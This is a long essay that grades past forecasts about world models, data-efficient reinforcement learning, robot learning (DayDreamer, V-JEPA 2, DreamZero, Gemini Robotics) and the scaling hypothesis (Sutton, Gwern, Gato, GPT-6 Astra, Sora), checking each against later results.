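Their explanation is a problem related to model exploitation. The agent learns its value estimates from the actions its policy would take, but a planner considers other actions and tends to choose those whose value the agent overestimates. MRS.Q keeps ten value estimates and uses the lowest, which made planning useful again without a better model.

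They also show that a perfect model doesn't guarantee good planning. Suppose only one of ten actions is right at each step, and the planner tries 1,000 random sequences. It has a 63% chance of finding the right sequence of three actions, but only about one chance in ten million of finding the right sequence of ten. Real planners search less randomly, but they still usually plan only a few steps ahead.

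Two more results from 2026 show how close model-based and model-free methods have become. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) matched the final performance of BMPC, a strong planning agent, with 57% fewer steps, and reported the best data efficiency so far on HumanoidBench and the DeepMind suite. BMPC is also model-based, so the 57% does not measure an advantage over model-free agents. In the same month, *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) presented DR.Q, which improves on how MR.Q uses prediction to learn representations and reportedly matches or beats strong agents of both kinds.

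The prediction that model-based methods would stay more data-efficient was wrong in general, because BBF, a model-free method, is a counterexample. A narrower prediction, limited to simulated humanoids, would look correct as of late 2026. OpenAI's 2018 claim that using a model *can* greatly reduce the experience needed was correct, since it only has to hold in some cases, and it holds for EfficientZero.

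### A forecast its author graded

1a3orn ended the 2021 essay by predicting that other researchers would surpass EfficientZero within six to 24 months, "in private if not in public". 1a3orn expected data efficiency to improve by at least 25% towards the start of that period and at least 100% towards its end. (The essay's introduction gives the period as three to 24 months.) A 100% gain would mean reaching the same score with half the data, or about one hour of play. 1a3orn argued that one paper had found three separate improvements without any great conceptual leap, so there were probably more that would be easy to find.

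A little over a year later, 1a3orn reviewed the essay and called this prediction wrong because EfficientZero still had the best results on Atari. That was fair for the 25% gain, since its deadline had passed. The deadline for the 100% gain was late 2023, so on this report's scale it was not yet due.

BBF came out in May 2023, well within the forecast period. After the same two hours of play, its interquartile mean was 2.5 percentage points higher than EfficientZero's, but its median was lower. These results don't suggest a doubling, so the forecast failed at its due date. The words "in private" in the forecast don't change that, because nobody outside the laboratories could check private results.

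The December 2026 verdict is also "failed", but with less confidence. EfficientZero and Chen and colleagues' agent differ by five points on the interquartile mean. Scores after a fixed amount of play don't translate directly into hours saved, so agents may have achieved a 25% gain by now, but none of these results shows an agent reaching the same performance with half the play.

The essay gives a good reason for the slowdown. Data efficiency on Atari had improved roughly 500-fold in six years. 1a3orn pointed out that another 500-fold improvement would mean mastering a game in under 30 seconds, which is probably impossible even for a superintelligence, because a player needs longer than that to learn the rules. 1a3orn therefore expected diminishing returns only after further large gains, but they apparently set in almost at once.

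The essay also predicted that within one to four years, research on data efficiency would shift from single games to agents that handle many tasks. 1a3orn later marked this correct, citing DreamerV3 and DeepMind's multi-task agent Gato. That seems generous, because DreamerV3 trains a new agent for each task and researchers were still publishing Atari 100k results in November 2026. The prediction is too vague to score because it doesn't specify how much research had to change to count as a shift.

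### Why one game at a time was not enough

An agent on Atari 100k starts each game with a randomly initialised network, so it can't use what it learned about moving objects in Pong when it begins Breakout, though both games involve a paddle and a ball. The benchmark therefore measures how fast an agent learns from scratch. The human tester also had only two hours with each game, but already had a lifetime of experience seeing and handling objects.

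Keeping the network between games might not have helped. Irpan noted in 2018 that an agent trained on one Atari game doesn't generalise to others, because all its learning goes into a single goal. 1a3orn expected MuZero's descendants to have particular trouble generalising, since they build their hidden states around the current game's rewards, and details that are irrelevant to those rewards may be essential in another game.

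Even new levels of the same game are difficult. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on Procgen, a set of games that generate their levels automatically. They trained on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, 250 times the Atari limit, and tested on other levels. The average test score was 0.40 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.33 for PPO. Atari agents see the same layouts in training and testing, so they can do well without generalizing to new ones.

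Pretrained models gained most where a new task drew on knowledge they already had. A language model can often pick up a new writing task from one or two examples in its prompt. That is far more data-efficient than any Atari result if only practice on the new task counts. It looks much worse if the trillions of words in pretraining count too, but a fair comparison would then also have to include what the human tester learned in childhood. Developers can reuse one pretrained model for every later task, whereas EfficientZero's two hours of training on one game don't help it with the next.

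Sharing one world model across many tasks could reduce the data needed. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes EZ-M, a model-based agent that learns several humanoid tasks together, such as walking, crawling and climbing stairs. With 16 million parameters, it reportedly needed less data than BRC, a multi-task agent with a billion parameters. These tasks have much more in common than Atari games do, because the robot's body and the laws of physics stay the same. What a model learns from walking can therefore plausibly help with climbing stairs.

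Irpan also expected that good world models would "transfer well to new tasks". That part of his forecast is not yet due. EZ-M gives it some early support, but only among tasks that share a body and a simulator.

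## The forecast of data-efficient robots

Data efficiency matters far more for physical robots than in Atari games. Unlike a simulated humanoid, which can fall over a million times without damage, a physical robot wears out. It also practises in real time and often needs a person to put it back on its feet.

A world model can be used in four ways in robotics. A robot can plan with it at run time, as the cup robot did, or train inside it beforehand, as the Doom agent did. The model can also generate training data for a separate policy, such as synthetic video of pushes. Finally, before trying a finished policy on a real robot, developers can use the model to estimate how often the policy will succeed.

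### What the forecasters expected

The forecasts came largely from the University of California, Berkeley. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, hoped that robots would learn to predict the effects of their actions "without detailed human supervision". They expected that as video prediction improved, "model-based methods will become increasingly more powerful". They added that models working at several time scales might make it practical to plan "highly elaborate skills", but they gave no dates for any of these advances.

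Finn and Levine wanted to save human effort, and a robot that collects data without help can collect a lot of it with little human effort. They did not promise that robots would need little data.

In two 2017 papers, Anusha Nagabandi, Levine and colleagues argued that model-based methods could in principle learn from much less experience, but that researchers had struggled to make this work with large neural networks. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues similarly argued that ordinary deep RL needed too much interaction to be practical for physical robots, and that a robot that could predict the results of its actions would need less trial and error.

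### Planning from predicted video

Finn and Levine had ten robot arms make 50,000 pushes in bins that each held 10 to 20 objects. The arms moved at random, and nobody labelled the recordings. If each push took about three seconds, as the later test pushes did, the arms moved for a combined 42 hours or so.

A network then learned to predict the next camera images from the last two images, the gripper's position and the planned commands. It did so by estimating where the contents of each pixel would move. Suppose a user marks a point on a cup, and Pₜ(x′) is the probability that this point is at pixel x′ at time t. If Fₜ(x, x′) is the model's probability that whatever is at x′ moves to x, then

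Pₜ₊₁(x) = Σ Fₜ(x, x′) Pₜ(x′),

where the sum runs over nearby pixels x′. Repeating the step gives the probability that the point ends up at the goal the user chose.

The planner started with 40 random commands and kept the ten with the highest probability of success. It drew new commands similar to those ten and repeated this for four rounds. The robot carried out the best command for a fifth of a second, took a new image and planned again. The model predicted only about 0.8 seconds ahead.

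The test consisted of ten tasks, mostly with objects that were not in the training data. The marked points started an average of 5.1 pixels from their goals, in images 64 pixels wide. Random movement reduced the distance to 4.05 pixels, a simple rule that moved the gripper towards the goal and corrected its course reduced it to 3.19, and planning with the model reduced it to 2.52. The model therefore halved the distance, but its lead over the simple rule is only about one standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations over the ten tasks. (Both methods did the same tasks, so a paired comparison might be more favourable.)

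In one test, the arm hid a can from the camera, and the system lost track of the can, so the arm later bumped into it. In another, the robot was supposed to rotate an empty bottle, but it pushed too near the centre of mass and the bottle slid instead of turning.

A 2018 follow-up by Frederik Ebert, Finn, Levine and colleagues extended the approach to soft objects such as cloth. Wu and colleagues later criticised this line of work for handling only short tasks and having to generate images while planning, which takes a lot of computation.

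Nagabandi's group avoided images at first. Their simulated robots predicted a few numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and planned by trying random sequences of actions. Starting a model-free learner from the resulting controller cut the experience needed by a factor of three to five. In the other 2017 paper, a small legged robot learned to follow a route from less than 17 minutes of data. Two years later the group taught a robot hand to rotate two balls in its palm after about four hours of real practice. These very small amounts of data are better evidence for the data-efficiency forecast than the pushing experiments are.

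### An hour of practice on a real robot

Wu and colleagues applied Dreamer, the agent that learns from imagined 16-step sequences, to four physical robots. They used no simulator or human demonstrations and kept the same settings for every robot.

One program controlled the robot and recorded what happened. Meanwhile, another kept updating the world model and trained the policy on thousands of imagined sequences at once. The policy learned from far more imagined commands than the 20 per second that the four-legged robot could try.

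| Robot and task | Real practice | Dreamer | Model-free agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1, four legs: roll over, stand up and walk | 1 hour | Walked at the target speed | SAC learned only to roll over |
| UR5 arm: move balls between two bins | 8 hours | 2.5 balls a minute, close to a person with a joystick | Rainbow and PPO dropped the balls back in the same bin |
| XArm, a cheaper arm: move a soft object between two bins | 10 hours | 3.1 moves a minute, about as fast as a person | Rainbow dropped the object back in the same bin |
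| Sphero, on wheels: drive to a fixed goal | 2 hours | Reached the goal reliably | DrQv2 did about as well |

The walking robot rolled off its back within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later. When the hour ended, the researchers began knocking it down with a pole. Within ten more minutes, it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

The ball task shows how imagined practice can help. Picking up a ball earned 1 point, dropping it back in the same bin lost 1 point, and dropping it in the other bin earned 10. An agent has to carry a ball to the other bin before it can learn about the 10-point reward. Dreamer made little progress for two hours, but once its model could predict the larger reward, it could practise the whole movement in imagination.

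The result with the walking robot comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how often the method would work. The researchers also supplied a good deal of knowledge through the reward. It had one part for being upright, one for the positions of each of three sets of joints, and one for moving forward, and each part counted only once the robot had nearly mastered the ones before it. People also had to intervene whenever the robot reached the end of the available floor, though they did not change its pose or the direction it faced. None of the model-free agents got more practice time than Dreamer, so they might only have been slower to learn.

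The data also had to be recent. The XArm trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when morning sunlight came through the windows. It recovered in about five hours, which was still faster than training from scratch.

Wu and colleagues' claim that a world model makes learning on a real robot practical held for simple tasks, but their own experiment established it, so it was a finding more than a forecast. The stronger claim that robots need a world model to learn this fast failed within months, when Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Levine trained the same type of four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes with a carefully tuned model-free method (*A Walk in the Park*, 2022). Their robot did not have to learn to roll over and stand up first, so the times aren't directly comparable. But they are close enough to suggest that much of Dreamer's advantage over SAC came from how well researchers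 had tuned each algorithm, as it did on Atari.

### Simulators for walking, demonstrations for hands

Neither approach became the usual way to train a robot. For walking, engineers mostly used hand-written simulators and randomly varied the friction, weights and motor strengths so that the policy would also work with the real values. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of four-legged robots at once. Learning to walk from an hour of real practice is impressive, but it has little practical value if a simulator can train the policy in minutes.

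Simulators are less useful for teaching robots to handle objects, because contact, cloth and liquids are hard to simulate accurately. Developers relied mainly on demonstrations for these tasks. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and a network learns to copy the movements. This method needs no world model, but it takes a lot of human time, which Finn and Levine had hoped to save.

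### Planning after a million hours of video

World models returned to robotics with a different source of data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta model that learned first from internet video and then from robot recordings. In the first stage, developers hid parts of a video and the network predicted an abstract summary of what was missing rather than its pixels, which is the kind of prediction LeCun favours. According to Zidan and colleagues, the first stage used more than a million hours of video, and the second used less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms.

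In the second stage, the model learned to predict how an arm's movements would change the summary. To plan, the system converts a picture of the goal into a summary z_g. It then searches for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

‖f(z, a₁, …, a_H) − z_g‖,

where z summarises the present image and f is the model's prediction. As in the 2016 experiments, the robot carries out the first action and plans again. No reward is involved, and the arms in the tests had not practised the tasks or contributed any of the training data.

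The arms picked up a cup and put it in a given place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that learned by copying demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The system took about 16 seconds to plan a single movement, which is slow. Planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's model that generates video frames, took about four minutes, so predicting summaries was much more practical.

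These results depend on more human help than the phrase "62 hours of unlabeled robot video" suggests. The video comes from Droid, a public dataset in which people steered the arms, so the movements were human demonstrations. "Unlabeled" means only that nobody marked the goals or rewards. People also supplied intermediate goals, such as a picture of the gripper holding the cup, because the model could not plan the whole task from one final picture.

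Finn and Levine's forecast about improving video prediction came true. In 2016 a robot could push an unfamiliar object somewhat closer to a goal, and by 2025 a robot could usually pick up such an object and put it in the right place. Their remark that planning "may" become practical for highly elaborate skills is too vague to score. It is too early to judge the firmer claim that such planning will become practical, but the need for intermediate goals suggests that this won't happen soon.

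*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) places DayDreamer and V-JEPA 2 in a single line of development, in which large-scale data and world models lead to robots that can generalise. This oversimplifies the history, because DayDreamer used no large-scale data. Its robot learned one task from scratch, whereas V-JEPA 2 can attempt a new task because most of its learning happened before it controlled a robot.

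### Video predictors that choose the action

In 2026 several developers turned video generators into robot policies. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced Nvidia's DreamZero, a single network that predicts the next video frames and the robot's actions together, without comparing alternative actions. After the robot carries out the predicted actions, the software replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with the frames the camera recorded. Errors therefore can't accumulate from one prediction to the next, as they do when a model generates a long sequence from its own predictions.

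In tests of new tasks and surroundings on real robots, DreamZero did more than twice as well as the leading policies that did not predict video. It could also adapt to a different robot using 30 minutes of data. That is less than DayDreamer's robot needed to learn to walk, but DreamZero started from a 14-billion-parameter video model already trained on a very large amount of video.

Cosmos Policy, also from Nvidia, is the Cosmos video model trained further on demonstrations from the robot it will control. It succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, and in 67.1% on RoboCasa, a harder set in simulated kitchens. Cosmos Policy predicts actions, future images and how well an attempt is likely to turn out, so it can also plan by comparing several candidate actions before choosing one.

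For its household humanoid, NEO, the robotics company 1X uses a video model to generate a clip of the robot doing what the user asked, and a second network to predict which movements would produce that clip. Mirror separated the two predictions in the same way in Minecraft.

The original forecasters expected a robot to consult its world model before acting or to practise inside it. In DreamZero, most of the benefit seems to come from the training itself, because a network that has learned to predict how objects move needs less data to learn how to move them. Atari agents also gained from learning to predict, even when they never planned. The forecast that learned models would reduce the robot data needed for manipulation therefore came true, but not in the way the forecasters had described.

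### Making data and testing policies

A video model can also help a policy that contains no world model. DreamGen, a 2025 project led by Nvidia, adapted a video generator to a humanoid robot and used it to make clips of the robot doing new things. Another network estimated the robot's movements in each clip, and a policy learned from the clips and estimated movements as if they were real recordings. The robot learned 22 new behaviours, such as pouring, although people had demonstrated only picking things up and putting them down in a single room.

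This does save human time, but the method can only add what the video generator has already learned. For example, the generator can pass on how cloth folds if it has learned that from film. If it is wrong about how hard a gripper has to squeeze, the policy learns the error. Developers can remove clips that look impossible, but they can't catch errors in force this way because force isn't visible.

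Less obviously, testing also takes many trials. If a laboratory wants a two-standard-error difference between a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 85%, it needs about 460 trials of each. Running these trials on physical robots can take days, and developers constantly produce new versions of a policy.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind described a way to run such tests inside Veo, its video generator. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, and Veo generates the next image. The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. Veo predicted which versions would do better in both familiar and altered scenes. The researchers also used it to look for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone.

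Ranking policies is easier than predicting their exact success rates. If the model makes every cup a little too easy to grasp, all the policies look better than they are, but their order may stay the same. Policies also have less opportunity to exploit the model in a test bed than in training, because they don't learn from their test scores. The risk returns if developers test hundreds of versions and always keep the one with the highest simulated score.

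Yang proposed that agents should do most of their training and testing in world models. It is too early to judge this proposal for robots. Generated data and generated tests both work in published experiments, but developers still check them against real demonstrations and trials.

### What the robots on the production line use

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It usually builds on a pretrained model that handles images and language, and it does not have to predict what the camera will see next.

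The model's best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The report also says that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long the work took.

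The 96% figure is hard to interpret without the number of trials. If it means 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. Its meaning also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each bracket counts as one and a container needs ten, only about two in three containers would be filled without a mistake.

Results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a more detailed Chinese report, lists success rates for the new model and the one before it. The rate rose from 5% to 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The new model still folded trousers successfully only 40% of the time. Its predecessor was similarly uneven. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives a success rate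 of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% for screwing one in, presumably because the threads have to line up.

Developers trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on simulated practice. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, built digital copies of real scenes from images and generated thousands of varied practice runs in them, which developers combined with real demonstrations. Argon also analyzed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. The description by 智东西 doesn't make clear whether Argon itself or a conventional physics engine predicts how the objects move. If Argon does, this counts as using a world model to generate data and test policies. Otherwise, it is ordinary sim-to-real transfer with a faster way of building scenes.

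Developers are still collecting real data. In *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot 'Robot Park'*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in July that Apptronik had opened the 90,000-square-foot site in Texas to record robots at work, for training with Google DeepMind. The investment suggests that internet video and simulation are not enough.

Large-scale use is also still a plan. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement to put Apollo robots into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed.

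VLAs can also adapt with little new data. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, could adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Dreamer's robots each needed about that much practice to learn a single task. Evidently, a robot that starts from a large pretrained model can learn from little data of its own without a world model in the narrow sense.

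### Whether a million hours of video is a saving

V-JEPA 2 used over 16,000 hours of internet video for every hour of robot data. Whether it is data-efficient depends on whether the video is counted as well as the robot data.

One answer is that only the robot's hours should count. Data efficiency was always about experience of the real environment, which is slow and expensive to collect. The video already existed, and training on it doesn't wear out the robot. Pretraining also happens only once, however many tasks the model learns. If a model trained on V hours of video learns N tasks, and each task takes r hours on the robot, the total per task is V/N + r hours. With a million hours of video, V/N is a million hours for a single task but only ten hours per task for 100,000 tasks. The navigation experiments by Tong and colleagues, which needed very little robot data, also suggest that video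 can replace much of that data.

On the opposite view, pretraining moves the cost to somewhere less visible. Someone had to film the video, and only a few companies can afford the computing power to process a million hours of it. The cost per task would be low only if a model learned thousands of tasks, and V-JEPA 2's robots attempted a handful. Comparing its 62 hours with the ten hours that Dreamer's arm needed would also be misleading, because Dreamer started with no knowledge of the world.

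The first answer is right about the practical question of whether a factory can teach its robot a new job quickly. But the same answer must also apply to VLAs, so the few hours that On-Device 2 needs count as much as V-JEPA 2's 62 hours. Low use of robot data is therefore an argument for pretraining in general, and only a weak one for world models.

The second answer matters more for the forecast by LeCun and others in the late 2010s that robots with world models could learn from observation and a few trials, as animals do. The first part came true for simple tasks, since V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video and could then move a cup it had never practised with. The comparison with animals is not yet justified. By the age of four, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has seen about 17,500 hours of the world and can pick up almost any cup. V-JEPA 2 was trained on nearly 60 times as many hours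 of video and still dropped or missed the cup in one attempt out of five.

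## What the scaling camp forecast

The scaling camp expected data and computation to become so plentiful that the methods able to use more of them would win, so training on a million hours of video, as V-JEPA 2 did, would not have worried it. Four of the camp's claims can be scored separately: scaled-up text prediction would give machines broad capability; one large sequence model would take over games, control and robotics; video generators would become simulators of the physical world; and, more pessimistically, driverless cars would make no major progress by 2024.

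### A lesson from chess, Go and speech

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Researchers built human knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough came from rivals who used general methods and far more computation. In 1997, for example, a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of chess. Sutton described similar cases in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

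He explains this by the fact that computation keeps getting cheaper. Someone with a fixed amount of computation does best by adding human knowledge. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

Sutton chose his cases because they were prominent, so they can't show how often methods built on human knowledge do better than general methods that rely on computation. Robot walking is a mixed case. Walking policies learn by trial and error on a huge scale, as he would expect, but they do it in simulators whose physics engineers wrote by hand.

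Sutton's argument is compatible with world models. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and MuZero uses both by learning a model and then searching in it. He objects to building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He would accept a model that learns from video how cups behave, but would distrust one whose designers had decided in advance that every scene consists of solid objects.

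### Why predicting text might require understanding

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen applied this way of thinking to language models in response to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can just train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

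The argument rests on what a model still has to learn as its predictions improve. Gwern gives rough figures for the remaining error, in bits per character of English:

| What the model has learned | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Which words exist | 3–4 |
| Which words occur together | under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | about 2 |
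| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a human reader knows | about 0.7 |

A language model's loss falls a lot as it learns the easy patterns in text, but only slightly as it learns the hard ones. Suppose a 73-character sentence mentions Janelle and later refers to her with a pronoun. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character. It can make that mistake every time and still have a low average loss. To remove the last few tenths of a bit, a model has to keep track of who is alive in a story, what happens to ice cream in a freezer and what each guest at a dinner party wants. Gwern concludes that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to understand what the text is about.

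The other premise is that the error keeps falling as developers add computation. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, it followed

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives an error of 1.73 per token. A thousand times more would give 1.24, a reduction of 28%.

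Gwern writes that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's error, but the comparison apparently mixes units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, while scaling formulas normally use natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's error is 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by only about a quarter. This strengthens his argument, because a modest reduction brought the new abilities and another of the same size was within reach.

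Gwern had never found the scaling argument convincing before GPT-3, because many methods are universal in theory and useless in practice. He also noted that the necessary text might not exist, or that a model might use all its capacity memorising facts and never learn to reason. He answered "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn.

### Broad capability from text

A forecast of unspecified abilities is hard to fail. But Gwern did commit himself to breadth, since he expected large models trained on raw data to supply other systems with an understanding of the world, of people and of reasoning. Language models have since done well in areas that have little in common:

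- In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.
- On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, it operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes demonstrations in which it formatted legal documents, found its way around a Texas government website and built a 3D model of a car's transmission.
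- In October 2026 Nvidia reported that Astra had beaten specialised robot policies on a simulated test of handling objects.

OpenAI said at the launch that Astra probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The label is weak evidence because the company was announcing a product, but the claim about breadth doesn't depend on it.

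Besides predicting text, these models trained on images, examples of good answers and rewards. Even so, most of their breadth seems to predate the heavy use of RL. OpenAI's o1, for example, outperformed GPT-4o by a much larger margin in competition mathematics than in general academic knowledge.

The forecast that scaling up text prediction would produce broad capability came true. It deserves more credit than most others here because, according to Gwern, few researchers believed it in 2020.

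### Gato and the single model for everything

The next step was to treat everything an agent does as a kind of text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato converts every input and output into one long sequence s₁, s₂, …. Words become tokens in the usual way. A continuous quantity, such as the force at a joint, becomes one of 1,024 numbered levels. Training then minimises

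−Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

which is the language-model penalty with one addition, the factor mₗ. It is 1 for words and actions and 0 for images and other observations. Gato therefore never learned to predict what it would see next, and it isn't a world model in either the narrow or the broad sense. It learned to copy. Most of its data came from specialist RL agents that DeepMind had already trained, one task at a time.

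Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Larger versions did better than smaller ones given the same amount of data, which encouraged Reed and colleagues to predict that more data, computation and parameters would produce an agent that could handle many tasks and adapt to others "with little extra data".

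The Gato researchers' own evidence that the model could adapt to new tasks was mixed. Its training data, real and simulated, included robot arms stacking red blocks on blue ones, but no other color pairing. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. But on the Atari game Boxing, which the researchers had also left out of the training data, a network trained from scratch seemed to learn better than any of the pretrained ones.

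Nando de Freitas, one of the project's senior researchers, went much further on Twitter in May 2022, writing "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that solving the remaining "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. These were to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more modalities and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The Next Web reproduced his posts in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*.

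That list makes the forecast too vague to score. Better memory and innovative data are research problems, so nearly any route to AGI would fit the forecast. Gary Marcus, who attacked the posts, conceded that de Freitas knew making models bigger would not be enough.

Gwern made a more definite prediction that month in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). Looking two years ahead, he expected someone to scale up Gato, and he thought the resulting "Gato2" should be able to do robotics, coding, conversation, image generation, web forms, spreadsheets and games. He wrote that it "may or may not" generalise remarkably.

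No Gato2 appeared, and Gwern's expectation of a scaled-up Gato by mid-2024 failed. DeepMind's RoboCat (2023) extended the approach, but only to robot arms. In a later note on the forecast, Gwern marks generalisation "Unknown" and blames ChatGPT, which prompted Google to merge its two AI laboratories and put DeepMind to work on a rival language model, Gemini. He adds that scaled-up systems resembling Gato have begun to appear only recently, possibly including Gemini's robot models.

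By late 2026 the idea had returned in a form that Reed and colleagues had not described. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research group after finding that Astra could control robots directly. An OpenAI employee had connected Astra to a cheap arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and after several attempts it painted the bridge well. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's simulated test, Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 66.3% when it generated the robot's actions directly, compared with 51% for the specialised policies.

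Astra is far from replacing those policies in a factory. In tests reported in 虎嗅's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but placed a round puzzle piece in only two. One decision took 18.56 seconds, and putting a pen in a holder once took four hours and cost $55. A robot loading parts at BMW has 37 seconds per cycle, not quite enough for two Astra decisions. Gato, which its developers kept small for speed, issued 20 commands a second.

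Speed may improve, but O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that a model in a remote data centre also brings delays and connection failures that industry can't accept. He thinks such models may suit high-level planning, while fast control stays on the robot. A result reported by 虎嗅 is consistent with this view. When Astra only reviewed the candidate actions of a vision-language-action policy, the policy's success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% with no further training.

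Nvidia is backing both approaches. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) announced new world action models, which predict video and actions together, and tools that let general models write code for robots.

It is too early to judge the claim that one scaled sequence model would handle games, control and robotics. Astra makes it look much more plausible than it did in 2024. But the model that controls robots best in Nvidia's test is too slow for most of the control tasks that Gato could do.

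### Video generators as simulators

In February 2024 OpenAI predicted that scaling would produce world models, a forecast that belongs to both camps. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced Sora, which generated up to a minute of video from a written prompt. In it, OpenAI called scaling video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On Sora's launch page, OpenAI (2024) added that the ability to simulate the real world would be an important milestone on the way to AGI.

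Sora is a diffusion model that works on compressed video divided into patches, each covering a small area for a short time. Its developers didn't build in any knowledge of objects or three dimensions. Picture quality improved markedly with more training computation, and the trained model kept scenes consistent when the camera moved. People and objects often persisted while out of sight, and when a video showed someone painting, the brush strokes stayed on the canvas.

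OpenAI acknowledged Sora's failures in the report. Glass didn't shatter properly, someone could eat food without leaving a mark on it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The company considered further scaling a promising way forward.

Sora also wasn't a world model in the narrow sense, because it did not accept actions as input. It could generate footage of Minecraft, but it generated the player's moves too. The newsletter article *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* was right to ask whether Sora had learned a world model.

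Tests of physical accuracy soon raised doubts. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding balls, where the correct outcome is known exactly. With more data and larger networks, the predictions became almost perfect for situations like those in training. Scaling did not help with speeds and sizes outside the training range. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example rather than apply the law of motion. In matching examples, they prioritised colour over size and size over speed, even though colour does not affect how the balls move.

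For *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as objects falling or liquids spreading, and had Sora and several other video generators continue the clips. They set 100% as the agreement between two real takes of the same event, and every model scored below a third of that. Sora's videos looked the most realistic but were among the least accurate, which suggests that picture quality is a poor guide to whether a model has learned physics.

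Both tests used models that are now old. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the new version as more physically accurate and compared the original Sora to GPT-1, an early language model that hinted at later advances. OpenAI still believed that such systems would be critical for AI that deeply understands the physical world.

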